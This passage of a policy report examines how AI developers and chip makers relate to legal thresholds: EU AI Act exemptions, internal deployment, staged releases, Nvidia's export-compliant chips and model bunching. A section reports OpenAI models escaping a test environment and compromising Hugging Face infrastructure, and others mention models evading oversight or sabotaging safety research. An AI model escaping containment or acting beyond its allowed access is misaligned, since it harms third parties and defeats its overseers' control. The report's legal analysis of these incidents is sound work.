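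The index and the EU exemption can give nearly opposite results because the index mainly measures what others can learn about a model, while the Commission mainly checks what they may do with it. Qwen is sixth from the bottom of the index, but Qwen3-32B appears to meet every condition for the exemption. Alibaba released it under Apache 2.0, and its training took about 7 × 10^24 operations (33 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens), which is below the systemic-risk threshold. BLOOMZ is third from the top but might not qualify because its licence bans undisclosed machine-written text.

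### Open weights in American rules

California's SB 53 has no open-source exemption. A developer that publishes a frontier model's weights must produce the same transparency and incident reports as one that sells access to the model, so it can't reduce these obligations by choosing a different licence.

A short-lived US rule treated published weights much more generously. The Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It left published weights uncontrolled, in keeping with a long-standing principle that American export controls do not cover published information. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the better model. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule,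 before most of it took effect.

Under that rule, a developer could have escaped the control by publishing its weights, without disclosing data or code. But the rule was meant to keep those weights from foreign rivals, and publication would have given them to every competitor for free. No firm would do that merely to avoid applying for a licence. Having to give away the weights is also a safeguard in the EU exemption, but a weaker one, because a developer can qualify with a small model and keep its best one closed.

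### Would a stricter definition help?

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse want regulators to demand more than a licence. If a licence is enough to qualify as open source, they argue, a developer can publish the least informative part of its model and still get all the benefits. They compare this with fair-trade coffee, whose standard large companies adopted and then weakened. The EU justifies its exemption partly by the transparency of open models, and a model with undisclosed training data provides only some of that transparency. A stricter definition of open source would also stop companies that disclose little from drawing attention and funding away from research groups that disclose a lot.

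However, full disclosure of data can expose a developer to lawsuits and help its competitors, as Liesenfeld and Dingemanse acknowledge. A company forced to publish everything or nothing might publish nothing, and the public would lose access to the weights as well. Small developers could also fail a stricter test by accident. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) observes that computer scientists already struggle to license their work correctly on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The Commission may not want to risk fewer releases either, since it published a strategy in June 2026 that puts open source at the centre of its plans, according to Muto's *The EU Open Source Policy* (2026).

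Both sides probably overestimate what a change to this exemption would do. A company that lost it could still publish its weights and would face paperwork costing at most a few hundred thousand euros, so few would withdraw a model over losing the exemption or open their training data to keep it. The definition of open source would matter much more if governments attached larger benefits to it, such as relief from the systemic-risk duties or preference in public contracts. *Open source in the AI age* reports that G7 digital ministers have already approved a shared vocabulary for AI openness, to which the Open Source Initiative contributed.

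Liesenfeld and Dingemanse would replace the yes-or-no definition with a graded score, partly because a single definition gives lobbyists a single target. Scores could work like the EU's energy labels, which sort appliances into classes. But a legal exemption would still have to start at some score, giving developers another threshold to aim for. Developers could also exploit the weights given to each feature. In the 2024 survey, all 14 features counted equally, so a developer that disclosed nothing about its pre-training or fine-tuning data directly lost only two points, and could offset them by publishing a preprint and a model card.

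## Can the timing, label or place of a release keep a model out of scope?

A developer can't escape the EU's AI Act by calling a commercial release a preview or by limiting it to a few customers, since one customer in the EU is enough for the Act to apply. Keeping a model inside the company is more likely to work, because lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers models that a developer uses but never sells. California's and New York's laws cover internal use, though mainly for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer can also exclude the EU from a release. If another firm then brings the model into the EU as part of its own product, that firm takes on the duties under the Act.

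### Why developers release models in steps

Staged release means making a model available in steps, by audience, feature, place or date. Developers staged releases before any law gave them a reason to. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version less than a tenth the size. It feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, watched for misuse, and released the full model in November.

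Some developers stage releases because they don't have enough chips to serve everyone at once. A company that releases a new model to paying subscribers first can see how heavily they use it before offering it to hundreds of millions of people.

In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills. *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models*, by GGI, an alliance of law and accounting firms, notes that EU guidance on systemic risk suggests this kind of caution, including staged access and vetted users. A regulator that treated every limited release as avoidance would therefore discourage a safety measure.

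### How small can a release be?

A provider places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there in the course of a commercial activity. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this includes free releases and copies on a customer's own computers, and there is no minimum number of users. A developer that opens a model to 50 vetted companies, one of them in France, has the same duties as it would after a public launch.

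Selling only a finished product, such as a chatbot, doesn't keep the developer's model out of scope either, because the model inside the product also counts as marketed. Launching later doesn't postpone the duty to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model, because that duty can arise before training ends.

California and New York leave developers more room to delay, because access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model doesn't trigger their transparency reports. Without this exception, a developer would have to publish its report before outside experts could run the tests that the report describes. A bank that uses an early version to find flaws in its own software is a user rather than an evaluator, so its access would count as deployment. Early customers who use a model for their work and also send back comments are harder to classify. A developer could delay its report for as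 long as it can plausibly argue that evaluation is the main purpose of their access.

### Internal use under the AI Act

Developers often use a model internally for months before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that internal use carries its own risks. Companies often run internal versions that comply with any request, and may let these versions change code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Outsiders learn about this only if the company chooses to tell them.

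The Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service.

The European Commission treats internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights, so these exclusions don't protect such use. One of the Act's recitals exempts purely internal use that meets neither condition.

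Much depends on what "essential" means. A model that moderates posts on the developer's own social network is essential to the service and affects users' rights, while one that summarises staff meetings is probably not essential and probably does not affect those rights. A model that writes software is harder to classify. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI generated about 90% of the company's code. A company that depends on such a model to maintain its products could struggle to call it inessential, even if human programmers could in principle replace it. The same reasoning might cover an unreleased teacher model, since the developer needed it to make the student model it sells.

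### Pistillo's four readings

Matteo Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also co-wrote the paper on compute loopholes. He finds four ways the wording of Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, could cover internal use more generally.

| Wording in Article 2 | How Pistillo reads it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A provider puts a system into service | This includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU | An American developer gives its Dublin staff an internal coding system |
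| A provider places a system on the market | Commercial supply can include use in the provider's own business | The developer uses the system to run its European business more efficiently |
| A deployer is located in the EU | A deployer is anyone using a system under its own authority, even in-house | The Dublin office uses a system built in California |
| People in the EU use a foreign system's output | Output includes the results of internal research | A system in California designs experiments for the Dublin staff to run |

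He concedes that counting a company's use of its own system as "placing on the market" strains the phrase's ordinary meaning. It would also leave little difference between that phrase and "putting into service". A developer that had no staff or business in the EU and sent no results there would probably fall outside all four readings.

A more basic objection is that these readings concern AI systems, which are models combined with the software and permissions that let them act, while the duties tied to compute apply to models. Article 2 covers a model only when a provider places it on the market, and does not mention putting a model into service. Pistillo responds that the recital on built-in models treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. He argues that a useful internal model nearly always needs such a system, and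 that if the Act excluded these models, it could cover weak internal tools but miss the most capable ones.

Another sentence in the same recital, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote, is a problem for this answer. Under that sentence, the duties for models should "in any case" not apply to purely internal use that is inessential and doesn't affect people's rights. A developer could accept every step of his argument and still claim this exemption. His readings make it harder to argue that internal use is always outside the Act, but the dispute over the model duties is still about what counts as essential.

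Pistillo also examines the exclusion for scientific research, which he considers narrow because the model must be both built and used solely for that purpose. A flagship model that helps with experiments and drafts marketing emails would not qualify. The Act contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research but defines neither, so he borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, REACH. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented research as work to develop or scale up a product.

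Applied to AI, this would exempt a small model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception, but not a system that makes training runs more efficient. Pistillo sees problems with both halves of the test. Scientific research can be enormous, as at the CERN particle physics laboratory, and under the EU's data protection law the term is broad enough to include privately funded work. Judging by purpose is also difficult, because a general discovery about learning may end up in the company's next product.

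He finds the exclusion for development and testing easier to reconcile with his view. It covers work on a model before anyone puts it to use, so it would end when staff start using the model for their jobs. But the Act doesn't say exactly which activities come before that point, and a company that keeps changing a model while using it could claim development never finished.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

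In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Andrš (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. She argues that companies can't assume that models they never release are outside the Act. She thinks this matters especially because developers increasingly use AI internally to build its successors.

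Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that described the breach as a murky area for enforcement.

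An unnamed Commission official took a middle position, telling Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison makes sense as policy, but it is hard to find support for it in the Commission's guidelines. Under them, a model reaches the market because a developer supplies it or uses it for certain internal work, and OpenAI did not supply its model to Hugging Face by losing control of it.

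The Commission has a stronger legal case when a company also sells systemic-risk models in the EU. The duties for those models cover their whole lifecycle, starting with the large pre-training run, so the Commission can ask about testing and security before release. It can also evaluate models before release, according to Stan. This argument is weaker for a model that a company never intends to sell. Kwon and Casper find that the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show compliance, requires detailed capability assessments only for external releases. For internal models, it requires only high-level documents about the company's policies.

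The duty to report incidents may have a similar gap. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers that incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be.

At the end of August, the AI Office reportedly asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for documents on their internal security practices (Mondaq, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026). These inquiries may reveal the Commission's answer to the legal question, though a company could challenge that answer in court.

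### Internal use in California and New York

California's SB 53 avoids much of this argument by explicitly covering internal use. A large developer's safety framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also review its safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. It must send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. New York's RAISE Act has similar duties.

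Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively". The states receive summaries rather than test results and have no independent way to check the summaries. New York's register will identify large developers but not the models they use internally.

The revenue threshold creates another gap, because a well-funded laboratory that keeps all its models to itself earns nothing from selling them and could easily stay below the threshold. It would then have no duty to assess or report the risks of internal use, and it would not have to publish a transparency report until it deployed a model. Few companies would give up sales to avoid these duties, but one that planned to spend years on research before selling anything would avoid them anyway.

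### Previews, experiments and updates

In the EU, the name of a release has no legal effect. A free "experimental" chatbot that anyone in Spain can use is on the market if its developer offers it as part of a business. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping, but only before they reach the market.

Calling a release an update changes little either. Anything the provider later develops from the same pre-training run counts as part of the same model, so the provider must keep the model's documentation current and continue to assess any systemic risk. A new large pre-training run produces a new model, even if the provider keeps the old name.

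In California and New York, the distinction matters more because a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The laws don't define a substantial modification. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, and to follow that framework. The developer can choose a lenient test, but it has to publish the test and can face penalties for ignoring it. A smaller frontier developer doesn't need a framework, so outsiders may not know what test it uses.

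Suppose a developer treats a 10% improvement on its main safety-relevant tests as substantial, and releases four updates that each improve the model by 5% over the previous version. None of the updates is substantial when compared with the version just before it. But the second update is a 10.25% improvement over the last version that had a report, and the fourth is an improvement of about 22%. The state laws don't specify which comparison to use. A rule that measured every change from the last reported version would prevent developers from staying below the threshold by dividing a large change into small ones.

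The EU relies less on a single trigger because its duties continue between releases, but Kwon and Casper note that the company still decides when a model's capabilities have changed significantly enough to require a new assessment. Companies have already faced criticism for putting preview models into wide use before publishing safety reports.

### Models from before August 2025

Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the model rules. The European Commission says this deadline covers the model throughout its lifecycle, so it also applies to later updates. A developer that first released a model in July 2025 could add a large amount of reasoning training in late 2026 and not have to comply until August 2027. If it instead released a model from a new pre-training run, the rules would apply as soon as that model went on the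 market.

Even a free preview in July 2025 could have secured the extension, because the law ignores the preview label and counts the release as placing a model on the market. An outside firm that modifies an old model heavily enough to become a provider probably can't inherit the extension, since the modified model first reaches the market later, under its own name.

The extension is now of little use to developers. As of December 2026, it has less than eight months left, and a developer can use it only by continuing to build on a pre-training run from before August 2025. Few leading firms would hold back a better base model to save about €1 million in compliance costs. A court might also decide that a heavily retrained model is a new one.

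One concession to providers of these older models could last beyond the deadline. They need not retrain a model or make it unlearn data if this is impossible for past actions, if some information about the training data is unavailable, or if retrieving that information would be disproportionately hard. They must disclose and justify these cases in their copyright policy and public data summary. A developer with poor records from before August 2025 can therefore keep selling the model with gaps in its summary, provided it explains them.

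California requires a transparency report only for a new deployment, so the requirement needs no transition date. A frontier model released in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, apparently needs no report until its developer substantially modifies it. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so a model released in December 2026 would need a report in California but apparently not in New York.

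### Leaving the EU out

A developer that doesn't sell in Europe can still come under EU rules if its customers sell there. Suppose an American developer licenses a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into an accounting program and sells the program in Germany. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the model reaches the EU market when the program does, and the American developer becomes the model's provider even though it has never dealt with anyone in Europe.

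The developer can avoid being the provider by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover both distribution and use of the model, including its use inside products meant for the EU. If the Canadian company then sells the program in Germany anyway, it becomes the provider instead. Having no European customers would not be enough without such an exclusion. The guidelines don't give sample wording for one.

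The Canadian company would have to document a model it did not train and publish a summary of training data it may never have seen. If training the model took more than 10^25 operations, the company would also have to assess systemic risks and protect the model against theft, even though it might have access only through the developer's paid interface. Without the developer's help, it could hardly comply, and in practice it would have to leave the EU market or choose another model.

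The exclusion costs a developer its European sales, including those it would have made through other firms. It is therefore unattractive to the largest companies, but a developer with no European business loses little. The exclusion also does not prevent harm that crosses borders, since a criminal outside the EU could use the model against a European hospital.

Withholding a model from a single American state would be harder to justify. The RAISE Act applies only within New York, as Kwon and Casper note, so a developer based elsewhere might avoid it by keeping its models and their users out of the state. But it would lose customers in one of the country's richest markets, and if it also operated in California, it would still have to file nearly the same reports there.

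## Have AI developers and chip makers designed products around thresholds?

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has designed a series of chips to fall just under American export limits, and has been fairly open about it. Nobody has publicly documented a comparable case among AI developers. Disputes over their releases mostly involve voluntary promises, laws without compute thresholds, or the wording of a company's own safety plan. Data on training compute can't show whether developers quietly stay under 10^25 or 10^26 operations, because too few models fall near either threshold.

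### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China. The requirement applied to chips with both a performance score of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The performance score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Interconnect speed is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips.

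Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. Its interconnect ran at 600 GB/s, the lowest speed the rule covered, according to CRN's *Nvidia Revs North American Channel To Sell Workstation Version*. Within weeks Nvidia was selling Chinese customers the A800, essentially the same chip with the interconnect cut to 400 GB/s. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* quotes a spokesperson as saying the chip was below the threshold "and cannot be programmed to exceed it".

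Nvidia did the same to its next flagship, the H100, which became the H800. Data Center Dynamics, citing Reuters, put the new interconnect at around 300 GB/s, while other accounts give 400. Nvidia wouldn't disclose the exact differences but told Reuters that the 800 series was "fully compliant with export control regulations", as TechPowerUp (2023) reported. The H800 kept the H100's speed at AI arithmetic, so it scored about 15,800, more than three times the performance limit. It needed no licence because it stayed under the interconnect limit.

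The motive is unusually clear, because a customer with a free choice would not prefer an A800 to an A100. Slowing the interconnect made commercial sense only because of the rule. The change had some effect, since large models train on many chips at once and slower communication between them slows training. But according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS believed the altered chips could still provide "nearly comparable" training capability. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

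### How BIS changed the measure

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect limit and added one on performance density, which is the performance score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) says the density limit was meant "to preempt future workarounds". According to Export Compliance Daily, the workaround BIS had in mind was buying a larger number of small chips that together match a restricted one. Officials also said the density limit would capture the A800 and H800, but both chips already exceeded the old performance limit, so removing the interconnect condition was enough to catch them.

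Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a full licence if it scores at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. For chips below those thresholds, exporters must notify BIS if the chip scores at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. BIS then has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

Nvidia then designed three chips that avoided even the notification requirement. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, obtained the chips' specifications in late 2023 and described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". Each chip was within 4% of a limit.

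| Chip | Rule | Limit it stayed under | Its figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | October 2022 | Interconnect of 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H800 | October 2022 | Interconnect of 600 GB/s | About 300 or 400 GB/s |
| H20 | October 2023 | Performance score of 2,400 | 2,368 |
| L20 | October 2023 | Density of 3.2 | 3.1 |
| L2 | October 2023 | Performance score of 1,600 | 1,544 |

The H20's score is less than a sixth of the H100's, so it is a much worse chip for training. But when running a finished model, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The 2023 rule didn't limit memory speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the original H100. SemiAnalysis calculated that one of the new chips would outperform the H100 by more than 20% at running models. The rule also dropped the earlier limit on interconnect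 speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 a 900 GB/s interconnect, well above that limit.

The government changed the measure again in April 2025. According to a securities filing by Nvidia, officials told the company that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue. By late July the Trump administration had signalled that it might allow the sales as part of a trade truce with China, according to Fortune (2025).

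BIS took a different approach in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports of it to China can't exceed half of the number shipped to American customers, so a chip weakened to meet the limits can't qualify if no American buys it. The exporter must explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Tom's Hardware observes that these conditions effectively rule out chips made only for China.

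One chip that qualifies is AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900, less than 1% below the new limit. AMD launched it in 2024, long before the rule, so officials evidently set the limit just above an existing product. A product's closeness to a limit is therefore weak evidence that its maker designed around the limit, unless the product came after it.

CSET pointed out in 2023 that Chinese companies could also avoid the chip limits by renting computing power from cloud companies based elsewhere. BIS did not close this gap until November 2026, when it issued a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions (BIS, 2026). A data centre abroad now needs a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to Morrison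 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Secretary considers more likely than most to pass chips on (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

Nvidia had far more at stake than an AI developer near a threshold. Exceeding a chip limit could cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales, while a developer that stays under the EU's compute threshold saves about €1 million. Nvidia could also measure a chip exactly and sell the same design for years. Its case shows that a company will design to a published number when enough money depends on it, but is weak evidence of what a company would do to avoid paperwork.

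### Late and missing safety reports

No law in force at the time required the safety reports at issue in two 2025 disputes, so neither dispute is a case of regulatory avoidance. They resemble it because each company justified the missing report by describing its model as less than a full frontier release.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card, its usual safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the White House it would publish reports on significant new models, but the promise covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. Two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI released a stronger reasoning model, o3, with a system card. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 is therefore consistent with that promise, although critics objected that the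 model was a substantial improvement in coding and deserved a report. OpenAI published safety test results for GPT-4.1 in May 2025.

If OpenAI released GPT-4.1 today, its duty to report under SB 53 would depend on the model's training compute rather than its rank among rival models. OpenAI never disclosed how much compute it used, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the release would require a report.

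Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter, reported by *Time*, of breaking the safety commitments it had signed at the Seoul AI summit in 2024. Google replied that it was honouring them and that the model had undergone rigorous safety checks. The commitments call for public transparency but set no deadline for a model card, so both positions are defensible. A rush to compete with other companies would be enough to explain the delay, and the "experimental" label would not have taken the model off the EU market.

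### Meta and Mistral in Europe

In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, denied rights to the multimodal versions to people living in the EU and companies based there.

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations does not explain Meta's decision to withhold its multimodal models from the EU. Axios reported that Meta's difficulty was with European data protection law and whether it could train on data from European users. Meta had also just released Llama 3.1 405B, a text-only model far above the threshold, in the EU. The larger multimodal model was built from a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6.3 × 10^24 operations and so fell below the threshold.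 To avoid the systemic-risk duties, Meta would have had to withhold the 405B model. Meta's licence also let Europeans use other companies' products built on the multimodal models, so it would probably not have met the Commission's later test for excluding the EU.

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, according to PPC Land, a trade publication. The code is voluntary, and Meta's duties under the Act apply whether or not it signs.

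Mistral tried to influence which models the EU AI Act would regulate strictly. In late 2023 the French company, with support from the French government, lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models, arguing that these would hold back European companies and open models. The final Act kept lighter rules for open models below the systemic-risk tier. In February 2024, before the European Parliament's final vote, Mistral released its most capable model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights, and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of Parliament felt misled.

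Critics had reason to question Mistral's arguments, but the release did not help the company avoid any requirements. A closed model can't use the open-source exemption, so Mistral took on more paperwork by keeping the weights private. It had also offered another closed model, Mistral Medium, in December 2023, and it earned revenue by selling access to its best models.

### The first allegation under SB 53

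OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, has come closer to a legal test than any other model release. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its safety framework, which called for special safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research once the model reached "high" cybersecurity risk. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

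OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when high cybersecurity risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks" involving research, tool use and complex execution. That description doesn't settle whether the model met OpenAI's definition of autonomy, but it makes OpenAI's position harder for an outsider to accept.

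OpenAI accepted that SB 53 applied but disputed what its own framework required. The episode still partly resembles avoidance, because the company had set a threshold itself and then adopted a reading that placed its model under the less demanding requirements. Adding the condition openly, before it had a model to release, would have raised much less suspicion. Nolan reports that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

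California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and of misleading the public about its precautions. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. The complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. Neither has a compute or revenue threshold, so a smaller model or a smaller company would have been no defence. The EU AI Office's requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also concerned security practices and incidents, not suspicions that a company had kept a model under a threshold.

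### Do models bunch below the lines?

A test for bunching needs an estimate of how many models would fall on each side of a line without the law.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, provide a baseline forecast of how many models will exceed each threshold, using Epoch AI's data on notable models from 2017 to 2023, before the laws applied. They expect the total computing power available for AI to grow about fourfold a year and assume that 30% to 40% of it goes to training released models. They then divide that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. The table gives their median forecast for the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

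| End of | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

In April 2025 the actual counts were about 30 and 2. When Kumar and Manning ran their method on earlier years, the true counts always fell within its 90% range, but this was an easy test for the EU line, since no model exceeded 10^25 until 2023. The forecast count also differs from the number of regulated models, because it includes some models available only in China and leaves out modified versions whose makers may have duties of their own. If the line instead moved with the frontier, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest so far, Kumar and Manning expect it would capture about 15 new models a year, with little change from 2025 to 2028.

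The medians imply that about 15 new models a year will fall between 10^25 and 10^26, spread roughly evenly on a scale of powers of ten. At that rate, only about 1.2 a year would fall between 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25, the range where staying under the threshold was worthwhile for Firm B in the earlier example. If every one of those developers cut its model to just under the threshold, the number between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25 would rise from about 0.7 a year to 1.9, or from two models to five or six over three years. That difference might just be noticeable if the figures were exact and every developer responded.

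The figures are imprecise because leading companies rarely publish the parameters and token counts that the formula needs, so outsiders estimate compute from prices, chips or test scores. Mistral's chief executive told the *Wall Street Journal* that Mistral Large cost less than €20 million to train. At €10 million to €30 million per 10^25 operations, €20 million would buy between 6.7 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 operations, so it's impossible to tell from the cost alone which side of the EU line the model is on. If estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, models clustered at 9 × 10^24 would appear anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, hiding any gap above the line.

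Epoch AI's database is also limited because it includes only models that are widely used, highly cited, expensive, historically significant or the best at something. Kumar and Manning warn that its coverage worsens further from the frontier. As the frontier moves up, the database will therefore cover models trained with around 10^25 FLOP less completely, and a model that a developer deliberately kept small may not be notable enough to appear.

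Developers of open models often publish the numbers needed to estimate training compute, and several well-known models are in the upper part of the range below 10^25 operations. By the usual formula, Llama 3.1 70B took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, Qwen3-32B about 7 × 10^24 and Qwen2.5-72B about 7.8 × 10^24. These totals don't show that developers were aiming for the threshold. Qwen2.5-72B's developer could have trained it on a quarter more text and still stayed under 10^25, and Meta was already releasing 70-billion-parameter models in July 2023, before EU negotiators agreed on the threshold. Models of about that size can also run on a single server, which makes them much cheaper to offer than a model like Llama 3.1 405B.

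Chip supply can hold compute down too. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about eight weeks, using a third of the compute set by the EU threshold. Reaching the threshold at the same pace would have taken nearly six months. American export rules are a more plausible reason for that limit than the AI Act. A leading company can also reduce its training compute because another method works better. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, probably because reasoning training offered a better return at the time.

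Finding fewer models than forecast above a threshold would be just as hard to interpret. Kumar and Manning note that the rules themselves could discourage developers from releasing models above the thresholds, which would make their forecast too high. But slower growth in chip production would also make it too high. A planning document showing that a developer had cut a training run from 1.1 × 10^25 operations to 9.9 × 10^24 on legal advice would be much better evidence of avoidance than any count of models.

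## How did financial firms respond to rules based on size and legal form?

Too few AI models fall near a legal threshold to show whether developers are avoiding it, but thousands of American banks report their size every quarter, and economists have found many signs of avoidance in those reports. Banks near a size threshold slowed their growth, and some of the world's largest banks shrank around the one day a year when regulators measured them. But many banks didn't use a well-known device that would have made their capital requirements cheaper to meet, because they had little to gain from it.

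### Banks that stayed under $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set several thresholds based on a bank's total assets. A bank with more than $10 billion had to run annual stress tests, which estimate whether it would survive a severe recession. A new consumer protection bureau also examined it, and the Durbin Amendment's cap reduced the fee it earned when its customers paid by debit card. Many more duties began at $50 billion.

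*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) uses bunching below these lines to estimate what the duties cost. Without a size rule, the number of banks should fall smoothly as size increases, and the departure from that pattern shows how much banks limit their growth. Suppose the largest bank that chooses to stay under $10 billion would otherwise have grown to $10.5 billion. It has given up the profit on $500 million of assets, so avoiding the duties must be worth about as much to it as that profit. The earlier example of Firm B reasoned in the other direction, using the cost of the duties to predict which firms would bunch.

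The data covered 19 years of bank reports, from before and after the Act, according to Columbia Business School's *Avoiding Future Bank Collapse*. In slides from 2021, Alvero and colleagues estimated the total cost for a $50 billion bank at 0.52% of annual profits, or $4.16 million a year, about the cost of 52 extra compliance officers. Most estimates from surveys of banks were much higher. Alvero and colleagues also estimated that the wider damage was very small, with output at firms that depend on bank loans falling by 0.02%.

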